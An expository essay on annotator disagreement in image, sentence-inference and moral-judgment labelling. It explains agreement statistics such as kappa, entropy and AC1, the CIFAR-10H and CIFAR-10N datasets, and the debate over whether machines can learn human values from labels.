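# Disagreement on perceptual and linguistic labels as a baseline for moral disagreement

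## Why compare moral disagreement with disagreement about facts

Many machine-learning systems learn from labels that people supply. These people, called annotators, might say that a photograph shows a dog, or who was in the wrong in a quarrel. They often disagree, including about what pictures show and what sentences imply, yet machines have learned to deal with pictures and sentences. Disagreement about such factual questions therefore offers a baseline for judging moral disagreement, which some writers take as a reason why a machine could not learn human values from examples.

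In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) asked annotators to assign colour photographs of only 32 by 32 pixels to one of ten categories, including cat and dog. At that size a cat can look like a small dog, so two people may label the same picture differently.

People also disagree about what a sentence implies. Natural-language inference (NLI) is the task of judging whether a second sentence is true, false or undecided given a first. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, gave 100 annotators a sentence about a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute attached, and asked whether it follows that the person "is falling to safety with the parachute". Fifty answered that it does, and the other fifty answered that the first sentence leaves the matter open.

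The moral disagreements come from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask readers who was at fault. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) collected verdicts on 135 dilemmas from the forum, some close to consensus and some close to an even split. In one post they give as an example, the poster had not told a partner about being a millionaire. Readers can accept every fact in such a story and still disagree about whether the silence wronged the partner.

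### How a labelled dataset is made

Researchers can raise or lower disagreement through their choice of items, the individual things that annotators label, such as an image, a pair of sentences or a described action. Peterson and colleagues wanted small, coarse photographs because these leave room for people to differ. Nie and colleagues took their parachute sentence from a pool in which only three of five earlier annotators had agreed, and Chen and colleagues deliberately added divisive dilemmas. One therefore cannot tell from any one of these datasets how often people disagree in general.

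The datasets also differ in their annotators and instructions. Many annotators are paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Peterson and colleagues put ten buttons around each image and told workers to click one as quickly and accurately as they could. Nie and colleagues had workers choose between "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" and neither. Workers who felt uncertain still had to choose the best category, so a single stored label doesn't record any doubt. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) built the moral dataset in *Scruples* from the same Reddit forum, without hiring annotators for the main collection. Readers had volunteered their verdicts in comments, and a program sorted these into five labels: the author is wrong, the other party is wrong, everybody is wrong, nobody is wrong, or the reader needs more information.

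Annotators broadly get either own-view instructions, which ask what they themselves think, as the forum does, or guideline instructions, which ask them to apply a rule someone else has written. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) leaned towards own-view instructions. They asked for each person's "best judgment" about pairs of sentences and gave little guidance, because they wanted the inferences people make in ordinary life.

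Researchers also have to catch careless workers, usually by planting items with an obvious answer. Peterson and colleagues inserted one every twenty images and excluded anyone who scored below 75 percent on them. Lourie and colleagues used agreement instead for a companion set of paired actions, where workers said which of two was less ethical. They vetted workers by using a statistical model to rate each person's reliability by how well that person agreed with everyone else. This kind of test has trouble telling careless workers from careful ones with unusual opinions, because both disagree with everyone else.

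Finally, dataset builders have to turn several answers into one, and they usually store the majority label, the one most annotators chose. The parachute pair had five labels in its original dataset, three for "follows" and two for "undecided", so it was recorded as "follows". In one anecdote from *Scruples*, a poster shut the door on a salesperson before the sales pitch could begin, and a friend called this rude. All seven votes went against the other party, so the stored label is that the salesperson was in the wrong. But seven votes are few enough to miss a minority view. If one reader in ten sided with the friend, seven readers drawn at random would still be unanimous almost half the time.

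Majority voting makes sense if each item has one true label and annotators disagree only because some make mistakes. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski describe this as the prevailing assumption in their field. Suppose there are two possible labels and each annotator independently picks the true one 70 percent of the time. A majority vote among five annotators is then right about 84 percent of the time, and among twenty-five about 98 percent. Adding votes corrects for such mistakes, but it doesn't settle the parachute pair, on which a hundred votes split evenly.

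Peterson and colleagues make the point using *p*(*y*|*x*), the probability that a person gives label *y* to item *x*. Training on the majority label alone treats that probability as 1 for the winning label and 0 for all the others, which is the best policy only if people never choose the others. The alternative is to keep the label distribution, the share of annotators who chose each label, which researchers call a soft label when they use it to train a model. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) kept the whole distribution of forum verdicts for their moral dataset, reasoning that moral dilemmas "rarely have a single correct answer". It is disputed whether photographs differ from moral dilemmas in this respect.

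### The argument from the baseline, and its opposite

Someone who thinks that machines could learn human values might reason as follows.

1. Annotators disagree about some photographs and some sentences, and machines that train on their labels learn the categories well all the same.
2. Annotators disagree about moral items no more than this or, if they do disagree more, they do so for the same reasons.
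3. Disagreement that does not prevent learning in one subject does not prevent it in another where its amount or its nature is the same.
4. So disagreement among people does not, by itself, stop machines from learning human values.

The second premise can support the conclusion in two ways. If the amounts of moral and factual disagreement match, the argument needs little more. If moral disagreement is larger but has the same causes, the defender still has to explain why the extra disagreement would only require more labels or lower accuracy somewhat. The words "by itself" are also needed, because a machine might fail to learn values for reasons unrelated to disagreement.

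The opposing argument starts from what labels are about.

1. The animal in the photograph was a cat or a dog, whatever annotators say, and their answers scatter around that fact.
2. People who agree on all the facts of a moral case can still disagree, because they hold different standards of right and wrong.
3. Where standards differ, the majority label records which standard had the most adherents among those who voted, and further votes cannot turn it into anything else.
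4. So success with photographs is no evidence that machines can learn values from labels, and moral disagreement is an obstacle of its own.

Some research on contested labels supports the third premise. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026), a study of tasks such as hate speech detection, warns that models trained on combined labels may reproduce the majority's perspective, and recommends keeping the separate judgments or their distribution.

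A defender of the baseline has a reply, which is to stop asking for one label. Lourie and colleagues set their models the task of predicting how a community's verdicts would divide. They placed the work within descriptive ethics, the study of what people judge to be right, as opposed to what is right. On this approach the disagreement is part of what the machine learns. A prediction of 50 percent can mean that the model has no idea which way readers will go, or that it confidently expects half of them to go each way, and Lourie and colleagues changed the final layer of their models so that the output could express the difference. An opponent will answer that a machine which knows exactly how people divide over the millionaire still does not know how to act when it has to take a side. Much of the quarrel comes down to this. "Learning human values" can mean predicting people's judgments, and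 it can mean getting the right answer, and the baseline argument is a good deal safer on the first reading. (Moral philosophers have a neighbouring argument, from persistent disagreement to the absence of moral facts, which is a separate question.)

### Where the question comes from

The comparison grew out of a dispute about how precisely a machine would have to capture human values. In the 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of artificial intelligence, argues that a future not shaped by a detailed inheritance from human morals would contain almost nothing of worth. He imagines a mind with nearly all of human value except boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. Such a mind might replay one excellent experience forever. Another mind cares about the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, but not about whether it actually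 did either. "A single blow and all value shatters," Yudkowsky writes, though he allows that not every blow would do this. He treats human value as one thing with many parts and worries about losing a part, and his argument does not rely on disagreement between people.

Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts replied with a comparison to perception in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), which lists gaps in the argument that advanced AI threatens human existence ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Grace observes that one could equally call human faces fragile, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a face. But machines that learn faces from examples do not leave out the nose. Grace shows eight machine-made faces, all ordinary, but reports once seeing one made of neon green goo. A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, much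 as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. A system with plenty of examples would make small errors instead, and Yudkowsky's cases, in which a whole component drops to zero, are weak evidence about small errors. If AI learned Grace's values as well as it learns faces, Grace finds it plausible that it would carry them out better than Grace does.

Grace argues in the same essay that human values are "not a single point", because people would probably differ somewhat even after long reflection. If an AI's values fell within the range of human values, letting it decide the long-run future might be no worse, in expectation, than letting another person decide it. Grace concedes that this could still be a large loss for anyone who would find that other person's future much worse than their own. Grace also suggests that if people learn their values partly from examples, the differences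 between their values may be about as large as a machine's errors.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Grace compares how much annotators disagree on different subjects. Grace discusses machines' success with faces and the variety of human values separately. The baseline argument connects the two and adds a claim about annotators.

Critics of the faces example mostly objected to it on other grounds. They said that producing a typical face is easier than what a powerful AI would do, which is to search for whatever scores highest by its own measure, and that the image that scores highest on a face detector does not look like a face. Defenders answered that an agent can choose plans by its values without searching for whatever its own detectors would score highest. Critics also pointed out that one bad face in a million does no harm, while one bad decision by a powerful system might do a great deal. The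 objection most relevant to labelling is that people recognise a bad face at once but may look at a bad outcome and approve of it. Annotators who are all fooled in the same way do not disagree, so low disagreement does not guarantee good labels. This worry would remain even if moral and perceptual disagreement matched perfectly.

### Why annotators disagree, and what "different" could mean

Both numbered arguments depend on what causes disagreement, and researchers on labelling already distinguish some of these causes. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates variation in what annotators believe the correct label to be from error in how consistently they express that belief. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) adds that the same data can contain both error and genuine variation. To compare labelling with morality, we need to divide the causes slightly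 differently, into three sources.

An annotation error is a label that the annotator would withdraw after a second look or on learning the relevant facts. A worker who clicks "ship" while meaning "airplane" makes this kind of error, as does a forum reader who misses the line saying that the partner knew about the money. Labeling the coarse photograph of a cat "dog" is also an error, because the annotator would take the label back after seeing a sharper picture.

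In a borderline case, a category's ordinary meaning doesn't determine the right label, even for someone who knows all the facts. For example, an annotator might have to label a vehicle that is half car and half truck as either "automobile" or "truck". A moral example is whether keeping quiet about something nobody asked about counts as lying.

A difference of standard is disagreement that remains when annotators see the same facts but apply different criteria. In one sentence pair used by Nie and colleagues, a woman is on a bench wearing headphones, and annotators must judge whether she is listening to music. They will say yes if they look for what is likely, but undecided if they look for what must be true. In the millionaire's case, one reader may hold that partners should be open with each other about money, and another that money is private until marriage.

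These sources of disagreement can be hard to tell apart. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that people disagreed about whether "swatting" something has to be forceful, which one could describe as a vague word or as two rival definitions. We also can't tell from a vote count why people disagreed. The fifty-fifty split over the parachute could come from the vagueness of "falling", different standards for when one sentence follows from another, hasty reading, or some mixture of these.

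Moral labels differ from factual labels in degree if their disagreements have the same sources in different proportions. For example, clashing standards might explain a few of the disagreements about sentences and most of those about quarrels. Moral labels differ in kind if some of their disagreements have a source that factual labels lack. For example, two readers might agree on every fact and on what they mean by "wrong", yet each still think the other mistaken about the millionaire, while nobody could ever disagree about a photograph in that way. The amount of disagreement doesn't determine whether the difference is one of degree or kind, since rare moral disagreements may have a source unique to moral labels, and common ones may have only sources that factual labels share.

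It is harder than it looks to argue that moral disagreement differs in kind from disagreement about facts, because people can apply conflicting standards even when no moral question arises, as the example of the woman with the headphones shows. One possible difference is that annotators who are told to accept only what must be true can comply without giving anything up. Forum readers can also follow an instruction to count silence about money as acceptable, but some of them will still think that the millionaire did wrong.

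## How to measure disagreement on a common scale

Studies of photographs, sentences and moral dilemmas report disagreement in different units, including percent agreement, kappa and entropy. A kappa of 0.3 doesn't mean that people agreed on 30 percent of the items. Most of these statistics are calculated from how often two people gave the same item the same label.

### Counting disagreement on one item

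Percent agreement is the percentage of items to which two annotators gave the same label. The survey *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives an example in which two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. Both label the same 20 as statements and the same 50 as requests, so they agree on 70 percent.

With more than two annotators, some may agree on an item while others don't, so one counts pairs of annotators instead. If *c* annotators label an item and *n*ₖ of them choose label *k*, then

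pairwise disagreement = 1 − Σ *n*ₖ(*n*ₖ − 1) / *c*(*c* − 1)

This is the chance that two annotators drawn at random gave the item different labels. Suppose 51 people label a photograph, which is about the number per image in CIFAR-10H, the dataset that Peterson and colleagues built. Forty-six click "cat" and 5 click "dog". There are 51 × 50 = 2,550 ways to draw one annotator and then another. In 46 × 5 of them a "cat" comes first and a "dog" second, and in another 5 × 46 the order is reversed, so

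pairwise disagreement = 2 × 46 × 5 / (51 × 50) = 460 / 2,550 = 0.18

The parachute sentence, whose hundred votes split evenly, has a pairwise disagreement of 0.51. Averaging this measure over all items gives the dataset's pairwise disagreement, and subtracting that average from 1 gives percent agreement for any number of annotators.

Entropy measures how spread out the label distribution is. If *p*ₖ is the share of annotators who chose label *k*, then

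entropy = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

Entropy, measured in bits, is 0 when everyone chooses the same label and 1 when annotators split evenly between two. For the photograph, the label shares are 46/51 = 0.902 and 5/51 = 0.098. Their entropy terms are 0.134 and 0.328, which add up to 0.46 bits.

Entropy gives more weight to rare labels than pairwise disagreement does. If the five dissenters had each picked a different animal instead of all picking "dog", pairwise disagreement would rise only from 0.18 to 0.19, while entropy would rise from 0.46 to 0.69 bits. The highest possible entropy also increases with the number of available labels, from 1 bit for two to 1.58 for three and 3.32 for ten. Dividing by that maximum puts every task on a scale from 0 to 1, but it understates disagreement on a task with ten options of which only two are ever plausible.

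### Correcting for chance

Two annotators who choose at random between two labels agree half the time, and with three labels they agree a third of the time. Artstein and Poesio conclude that percent agreement on its own does not allow comparisons between studies. Kappa statistics try to fix this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce. If *A*ₒ is the observed agreement and *A*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

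kappa = (*A*ₒ − *A*ₑ) / (1 − *A*ₑ)

The formula is easier to read in terms of disagreement, with kappa equal to 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Expected disagreement is roughly what you would find if you shuffled all the labels among the items. So a kappa of 0.3 means that two people labeling the same item disagree about 70 percent as often as they would if they were labeling unrelated items.

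Cohen's kappa compares two annotators and calculates chance agreement from how often each one uses each label. In the example of the 100 utterances, one annotator calls 30 percent of them statements and the other 40 percent. Chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / 0.46 = 0.35. Fleiss' kappa also works for more than two annotators and calculates chance agreement from everyone's pooled labels. Pooling gives 35 percent statements, a chance agreement of 0.545 and a kappa of 0.34. The two kappas rarely differ by much, and Artstein and Poesio prove that the gap shrinks as the number of annotators grows.

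Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, 1 minus observed over expected disagreement, but it can weight some disagreements more than others, using a distance the researcher sets between each pair of labels. If all different labels are equally far apart, alpha nearly equals Fleiss' kappa. On a numerical scale the usual distance is the squared difference, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. Alpha can also be calculated when labels are missing, which matters when online workers each label only a few items. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing between these statistics, equates alpha for two annotators with Cohen's kappa. This is slightly wrong, because alpha pools both annotators' labels, as Fleiss' kappa does.

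| Statistic | What it measures | Data it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Share of items on which two annotators match | Two annotators and unordered categories |
| Pairwise disagreement | Chance that two random annotators differ on an item | Any number of annotators, unordered categories |
| Entropy | Spread of the labels on one item | Many annotators per item |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond chance, using each annotator's own label shares | Two annotators who both label every item |
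| Fleiss' kappa | Agreement beyond chance, using pooled label shares | Three or more annotators, the same number for each item |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Disagreement relative to chance, weighted by distance | Scales, missing labels, any number of annotators |

### Why kappa misleads across tasks

Correcting for chance creates a problem of its own. Suppose two annotators answer yes or no about 100 items and agree on 90 of them. If each says "yes" half the time, then

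*A*ₑ = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa = (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80

If each says "yes" 95 percent of the time, then

*A*ₑ = 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, and kappa = (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = −0.05

The annotators disagree equally often in both cases, but the first kappa is close to the top of the scale and the second is slightly worse than chance. (With ten equally common categories, the same 90 percent would give a kappa of 0.89.)

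Kappa reflects a real difference here. In the second case, each annotator says "no" to five items and they disagree on ten, so they never say "no" to the same item. UCSF's *Reliability and measurement error*, a teaching text, gives a medical example. Two radiologists each call five of 200 x-rays abnormal, but not the same five. They agree on 95 percent of the x-rays but never agree that any particular x-ray is abnormal. Artstein and Poesio therefore consider a low kappa on lopsided data justified. They show that when one label is rare, kappa is roughly the share of one annotator's rare labels that the other annotator also gave.

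Other statisticians regard the low value as a paradox to avoid. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials. The evaluators agreed 84 percent of the time on whether a trial had randomised individuals or whole communities, but kappa was 0.04. Nearly all the trials had randomised individuals, and one evaluator never chose "community". Zec and colleagues recommend replacing kappa with AC1, which Gwet (2008) proposes as a more stable alternative in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*. For two labels, AC1 sets chance agreement at 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the overall share of one label. This is never more than 0.5 and gets smaller as the labels become more lopsided. For the clinical trials, AC1 was 0.88.

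But AC1 gives 0.80 to the annotators who split their answers evenly, as kappa does, and 0.89 to the pair who never agreed on a "no". That ranking is odd if the goal is to measure whether people can tell two categories apart. AC1 mostly tracks how often people match, which pairwise disagreement expresses more plainly.

Two recent studies show both versions of the problem. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which covers AI harms that people describe on social media, kappa was exactly 0.000 in subsets where one annotator gave every item the same label. Kappa must be zero in such subsets because observed and expected agreement are equal. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), two questions had almost the same kappa despite different rates of disagreement. When annotators chose between two options, pairs agreed 72 percent of the time and kappa was 0.42. On a separate yes-or-no question,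 only 12 percent of answers were "yes" and kappa was 0.41. These two figures imply that pairs disagreed on about 12 percent of answers, compared with 28 percent on the first question.

This matters for moral comparisons because moral labels can be very lopsided. If 95 percent of the actions in a dataset are plainly acceptable, annotators could agree about almost all of them and still get a kappa near zero. A fair comparison reports pairwise disagreement, kappa and the share of each label, so that readers can see whether a gap in kappa comes from a difference in disagreement or in the mix of labels.

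### Comparing whole label distributions

None of these statistics shows whether two groups split the same way across the labels. Two groups could both have a pairwise disagreement of 0.18 on a photograph, with most of one choosing "cat" and most of the other choosing "dog", so researchers also compare the label distributions. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), which studies people's judgments of whether a statement follows from a text or from a picture, uses entropy to measure disagreement within each version and two distances to measure the change between versions. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares choosing each label. If 90 percent of one group and 70 percent of another choose "cat", with the rest choosing "dog", the distance is 0.2, meaning that a fifth of one group's votes would have to change to match the other's distribution. Jensen–Shannon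 distance compares each distribution with the average of the two.

The same tools can test a machine against people. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) recommends scoring models against the distribution of human answers in a population instead of the majority label. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained some language models on majority labels and others on the hundred judgements per sentence pair that Nie and colleagues had collected. The two kinds of model predicted the majority label about equally well, at 77 and 78 percent. But the correlation between a model's entropy and the annotators', which measures whether the model is unsure about the same sentence pairs that divide people, was 0.49 after training on majority labels and 0.64 after training on full distributions. Accuracy on majority labels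 is therefore the wrong measure of whether a machine can learn how people divide over a moral question.

### Other choices that move the figure

More options give people more ways to differ. Forum readers choosing among five verdicts can disagree about whether both parties share the blame, but their labels can't record that disagreement if the only options are "wrong" and "not wrong". Correcting for chance helps only partly, because extra options also create finer distinctions that people can draw differently.

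**Yes-or-no labels and graded scales.** If two people rate an action 3 and 4 on a five-point scale of wrongness, they disagree when only exact matches count as agreement. If a researcher then converts the scale to yes or no, they agree completely or disagree completely, depending on where the cutoff is. In *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026), raters scored the relevance of engineering documents as 0, 1 or 2. One pair agreed exactly on 73 percent of the items. Their kappa was 0.36 when every mismatch counted equally and 0.52 when larger gaps counted for more. Weighted kappa can still be low when the ratings are lopsided. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of automatic summaries of legal reasoning, ratings matched exactly 79 percent of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet even the weighted kappa was −0.11, because nearly all the ratings fell on one score.

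**Number of annotators per item.** Some measures of disagreement depend on how many people label each item. Suppose 90 percent of people would label an item "cat" and 10 percent "dog". On average, pairwise disagreement is 0.18 regardless of the number of annotators. But three annotators will be unanimous 73 percent of the time, ten annotators 35 percent of the time and fifty almost never, so the share of items with full agreement is hard to interpret without the number of annotators. Small samples also underestimate entropy on average. With three annotators, it averages 0.25 bits for this item, compared with a true value of 0.47.

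Kohli reports that most language datasets have three to five labels per item. When Kohli trained models on smaller samples of the hundred judgements, about ten annotators per item captured most of the improvement in matching the human distribution, but learning which items divide people took 20 to 50. Kohli expects the same pattern elsewhere, though not the same numbers. Even these numbers may be too low if each annotator has consistent habits, such as always judging strictly. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number of raters per item on one safety dataset rose from 40 to 100 when the analysis tracked each rater across items.

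Studies can report reliability for individual annotators or for a panel's average. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* reports an alpha of 0.57 for one annotator's grade and a reliability of 0.80 for a panel's average grade. Comparing an average from one field with individuals from another would show a difference that came only from the averaging.

**How researchers chose the items.** Hard cases produce more disagreement than random or typical ones, but selection can also change kappa without changing how often people agree. Suppose two annotators decide whether passages contain moralising. Each correctly labels 90 percent of the passages that do and 90 percent of those that don't, and their errors are independent. They agree on 82 percent of passages regardless of how many contain moralising. But kappa is 0.64 if half of the passages contain it, 0.51 if 18 percent do and 0.25 if 5 percent do.

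Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) changed the mixture in this way for *The Moralization Corpus*. They collected German passages containing moral vocabulary and looked for those that use moral values to support a demand. Such passages made up 18 percent of the main data but 49 percent (73 of 150) of the passages on which they compared annotators. A balanced test set is fine to use, but its kappa doesn't apply to the full collection.

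**Who the annotators are.** Student assistants found moralising in 23 to 24 percent of those 150 passages. The project's experts found it in 38 percent on average and agreed more with one another. Becker and colleagues suggest that the everyday notion of moralising is narrower than their definition. The experts may therefore agree more because they have absorbed the same definition. Groups also differ on questions that aren't about morality. *Threading the Needle* (2025) compares four inference datasets with labels from different groups of people, and the three labels kept the same order of popularity in only 43 percent of the comparisons.

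**Removing inattentive workers.** Strict filtering can make any subject look more settled, and the effect is worst where a minority holds a considered view. If a filter removed two of the five people who clicked "dog", pairwise disagreement on the photograph would fall from 0.18 to 0.12, whether or not those two had been careless. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested several common filters and found that most spammers labelled much as careful annotators did, and that removing more people usually reduced the variety of opinion without catching spammers more accurately.

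Instructions matter as well, since a written rule can produce agreement among people whose own views differ.

### Judging a claim that "moral agreement is only 0.3"

In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026), three annotators chose between two actions in 100 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should report a friend who bullies students. Pairs of annotators chose the same action 65 to 69 percent of the time, with kappas of 0.30 to 0.38. The same annotators also marked which action would be better for a particular person in the story, and pairs agreed 94 to 98 percent of the time, with kappas of 0.88 to 0.96. Both questions had two options and used the same stories, so the gap can't come from the annotators, the items or the number of options. But the stories were all dilemmas, so the figures don't carry over to ordinary conduct.

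Researchers use different thresholds for adequate agreement. A value of 0.3 is "fair" on one widely used scale, but Zec and colleagues treat anything under 0.4 as a sign of discordance, and many researchers who work with language data want at least 0.67, or preferably 0.8. Artstein and Poesio describe the choice of an adequate level as "little more than a black art". They also report simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which these coefficients were poor predictors of how well a machine would learn. Noisy labels did little harm when the disagreements were random, but labels with high agreement could still mislead if the disagreements followed a pattern. A moral minority that applies its own standard consistently would produce such a pattern, so equal kappas for photographs and moral dilemmas wouldn't show that both are equally learnable.

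To judge such a claim, a reader can go through these points:

1. Identify the statistic. A kappa of 0.3 with two evenly used labels means 65 percent agreement.
2. Look for the raw agreement and the share of each label. If one label dominates, kappa may be low even though people seldom disagree.
3. Check the number of options, and whether the researchers used a scale, weighted the gaps or merged categories.
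4. Find out how they chose the items. A figure from dilemmas applies to dilemmas.
5. Check who the annotators were, how many labelled each item, what instructions they had and whom the researchers excluded.
6. Ask for a margin of error. With 100 items and two annotators, a kappa of 0.30 has a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.11 to 0.49.
7. Ask what the figure is low compared with. Factual tasks can score badly too.

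Agreement can be low even on questions with no moral content. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional team read abstracts and labelled scientific outcomes for 90 items, and their kappa was 0.17. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues had researchers read papers on language technology and record what each one reported about its annotators. Alpha averaged 0.59. It was above 0.8 for details that papers state outright, such as pay, and lower where readers had to interpret a vague description.

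A fair comparison requires reporting at least the following for both the moral and the factual task: pairwise disagreement, a chance-corrected statistic with its interval, the share of each label, the options, the number of annotators per item, how the researchers chose items and people, the instructions, and any exclusions. Published work often omits some of this. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to audit 2,667 annotation tasks from 2018 to 2025. They found information about recruitment for 90 percent of the tasks, but released guidelines for only 34 percent and any account of training for only 19 percent. Releasing every annotator's individual labels would help most, since anyone could then compute the same statistic for both tasks.

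## Labelling small photographs: CIFAR-10H and CIFAR-10N

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 colour photographs that researchers often use to test image-recognition programs. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels and has one official label: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship or truck. In two studies, paid workers relabelled large parts of the collection. About 5 percent of their labels differed from the official ones in one study and about 18 percent in the other, so anyone who uses either figure as a perceptual baseline for moral disagreement has to know where it comes from.

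### Fifty-one judgements per photograph

Peterson and colleagues built CIFAR-10H from the 10,000 photographs that CIFAR-10 reserves for testing, a thousand from each category. *Capturing human categorization of natural images* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020) describes the procedure more fully. The researchers enlarged each photograph to 160 by 160 pixels, which made it easier to look at but added no detail. Workers first practised on three blocks of 20 photographs, repeating any block on which they scored below 75 percent. Each then labelled 200 photographs for $1.50, and the positions of the ten category buttons varied between workers. Of the 2,571 participants, 14 failed the attention checks. The other 2,557 supplied 511,400 judgements, or about 51 per photograph.

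On average, 95 percent of the judgements matched the official label. The figure for individual photographs ranged from 100 percent to zero, so nobody chose the official label for at least one photograph. That label may be a mistake in CIFAR-10, whose labels also came from people. An "error" in these studies means only a departure from the official label.

All annotators chose the same label for about 34 percent of the photographs. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) observed in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* that annotators used no more than two labels for about 77 percent. Battleday and colleagues sorted the photographs by entropy and found about 8,800 with low entropy, 1,000 with medium and 200 with high. People most often confused dogs with cats, horses with deer, and automobiles with trucks.

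Calculating the exact pairwise disagreement in CIFAR-10H requires the individual votes, but the average of 95 percent gives an upper limit. Two people both choose the official label, and therefore agree, at least 0.95 × 0.95 = 90 percent of the time, so they disagree at most about 10 percent of the time.

### Three quick labels per photograph

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, wanted labels with the kinds of mistakes that ordinary data collection produces. For CIFAR-10N, they had three workers label each of the other 50,000 photographs in CIFAR-10. Workers earned three cents for every ten photographs, plus a large bonus if they completed more tasks than average. Wei and colleagues never used the official labels to accept or reject anyone's work, and blocked only people whose answers followed a fixed pattern.

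The three sets of labels in CIFAR-10N differed from the official ones 17.23, 18.12 and 17.64 percent of the time. All three workers agreed on 60.27 percent of the photographs, and all three chose the official label on 59.79 percent. Agreement was higher in CIFAR-10H, where three people drawn at random from a photograph's annotators would all choose the official label at least 85 percent of the time. CIFAR-10H has a lower rate of unanimity, 34 percent, only because fifty-one people are less likely to be unanimous than three.

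Pairwise disagreement shows the same gap. When three people are not unanimous, at least two of the three pairs disagree, so pairwise disagreement in CIFAR-10N is at least 26 percent (39.73 × 2/3). This is more than two and a half times the upper bound for CIFAR-10H, although both datasets use the same ten categories and photographs from the same collection.

The practice rounds and the pay are more likely causes of this difference than the exclusion of inattentive workers, which can't explain much of it because Peterson and colleagues removed only 14 of 2,571 people. CIFAR-10H workers earned 0.75 cents per photograph and had to show they could do the task, while CIFAR-10N workers earned 0.3 cents before any bonus and had a reason to hurry.

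Some of the extra errors look like careless clicking. In the first of the three sets of labels, about 1 percent of airplanes are labelled "frog" and another 1 percent "deer", and most other implausible pairings are about as common. If careless clicks fell evenly across the ten labels, they produced roughly 5 to 10 percent of all labels. By this crude estimate, they would account for between a quarter and a half of the errors. Many of the rest are confusions that also appeared in CIFAR-10H: 13 percent of trucks are labelled "automobile", 11 percent of cats "dog" and 8 percent of deer "horse".

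### Errors cluster on hard photographs

If the three CIFAR-10N labels were independent, the share of photographs with three right labels would be the product of the three success rates:

0.8277 × 0.8188 × 0.8236 = 0.558

The actual share was 59.8 percent. The difference of four percentage points is about 2,000 photographs, far more than chance would produce. A mixture of careful and careless workers would not explain it either, since Wei and colleagues assigned tasks to workers at random. Some photographs must be harder than others, so when one worker mislabels a photograph, the next is more likely to mislabel it too.

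The clustering is easier to see in CIFAR-10H, which has 51 judgements per photograph. If every judgement had the same 5 percent chance of being wrong, everyone would choose the official label for only 7 percent of the photographs (0.95 to the power of 51). In fact, the judgements were unanimous for 34 percent, which shows that errors are rare on most photographs and common on a few.

Workers also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. All three CIFAR-10N workers agreed on 60.27 percent of the photographs, but all three were correct on 59.79 percent, so they gave the same wrong label to about 240 photographs. If their mistakes were independent, this would have happened about 30 times, even allowing for how often people generally confuse trucks with automobiles or cats with dogs. Wei and colleagues also used a neural network to sort the photographs in each category, such as deer, into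 five groups of similar-looking pictures, and found that the mistakes differed from group to group.

This limits how much a majority vote can reduce errors. A vote among the three workers lowered the error rate from about 18 percent to 9. It would have fallen to 6 if errors had been independent and spread evenly across the nine wrong labels.

### A hundred categories instead of ten

Wei and colleagues repeated the exercise with CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, under the same bonus and rejection rules. Each of 50,000 photographs went to one worker, who chose one of 20 groups, such as "trees", and then a category within it, with an example picture for each. In the resulting dataset, CIFAR-100N, 25.6 percent of the labels were in the wrong group and 40.2 percent named the wrong category.

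| | CIFAR-10H | CIFAR-10N | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 10,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Categories | 10 | 10 | 100, in 20 groups |
| Labels per photograph | About 51 | 3 | 1 |
| Quality control | Practice rounds and attention checks | Blocking of fixed answer patterns | Blocking of fixed answer patterns |
| Departures from the official label | About 5% | About 18% | 40.2% |
| Unanimous photographs | About 34% | 60.27% | Not applicable |
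| Pairwise disagreement | At most about 10% | At least 26% | Unknown |

Finer categories require distinctions that a tiny photograph may not show and that many people couldn't make anyway. Workers mixed up snakes and worms about 20 percent of the time. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label was wrong, so asking more workers of the same kind would often confirm the mistake.

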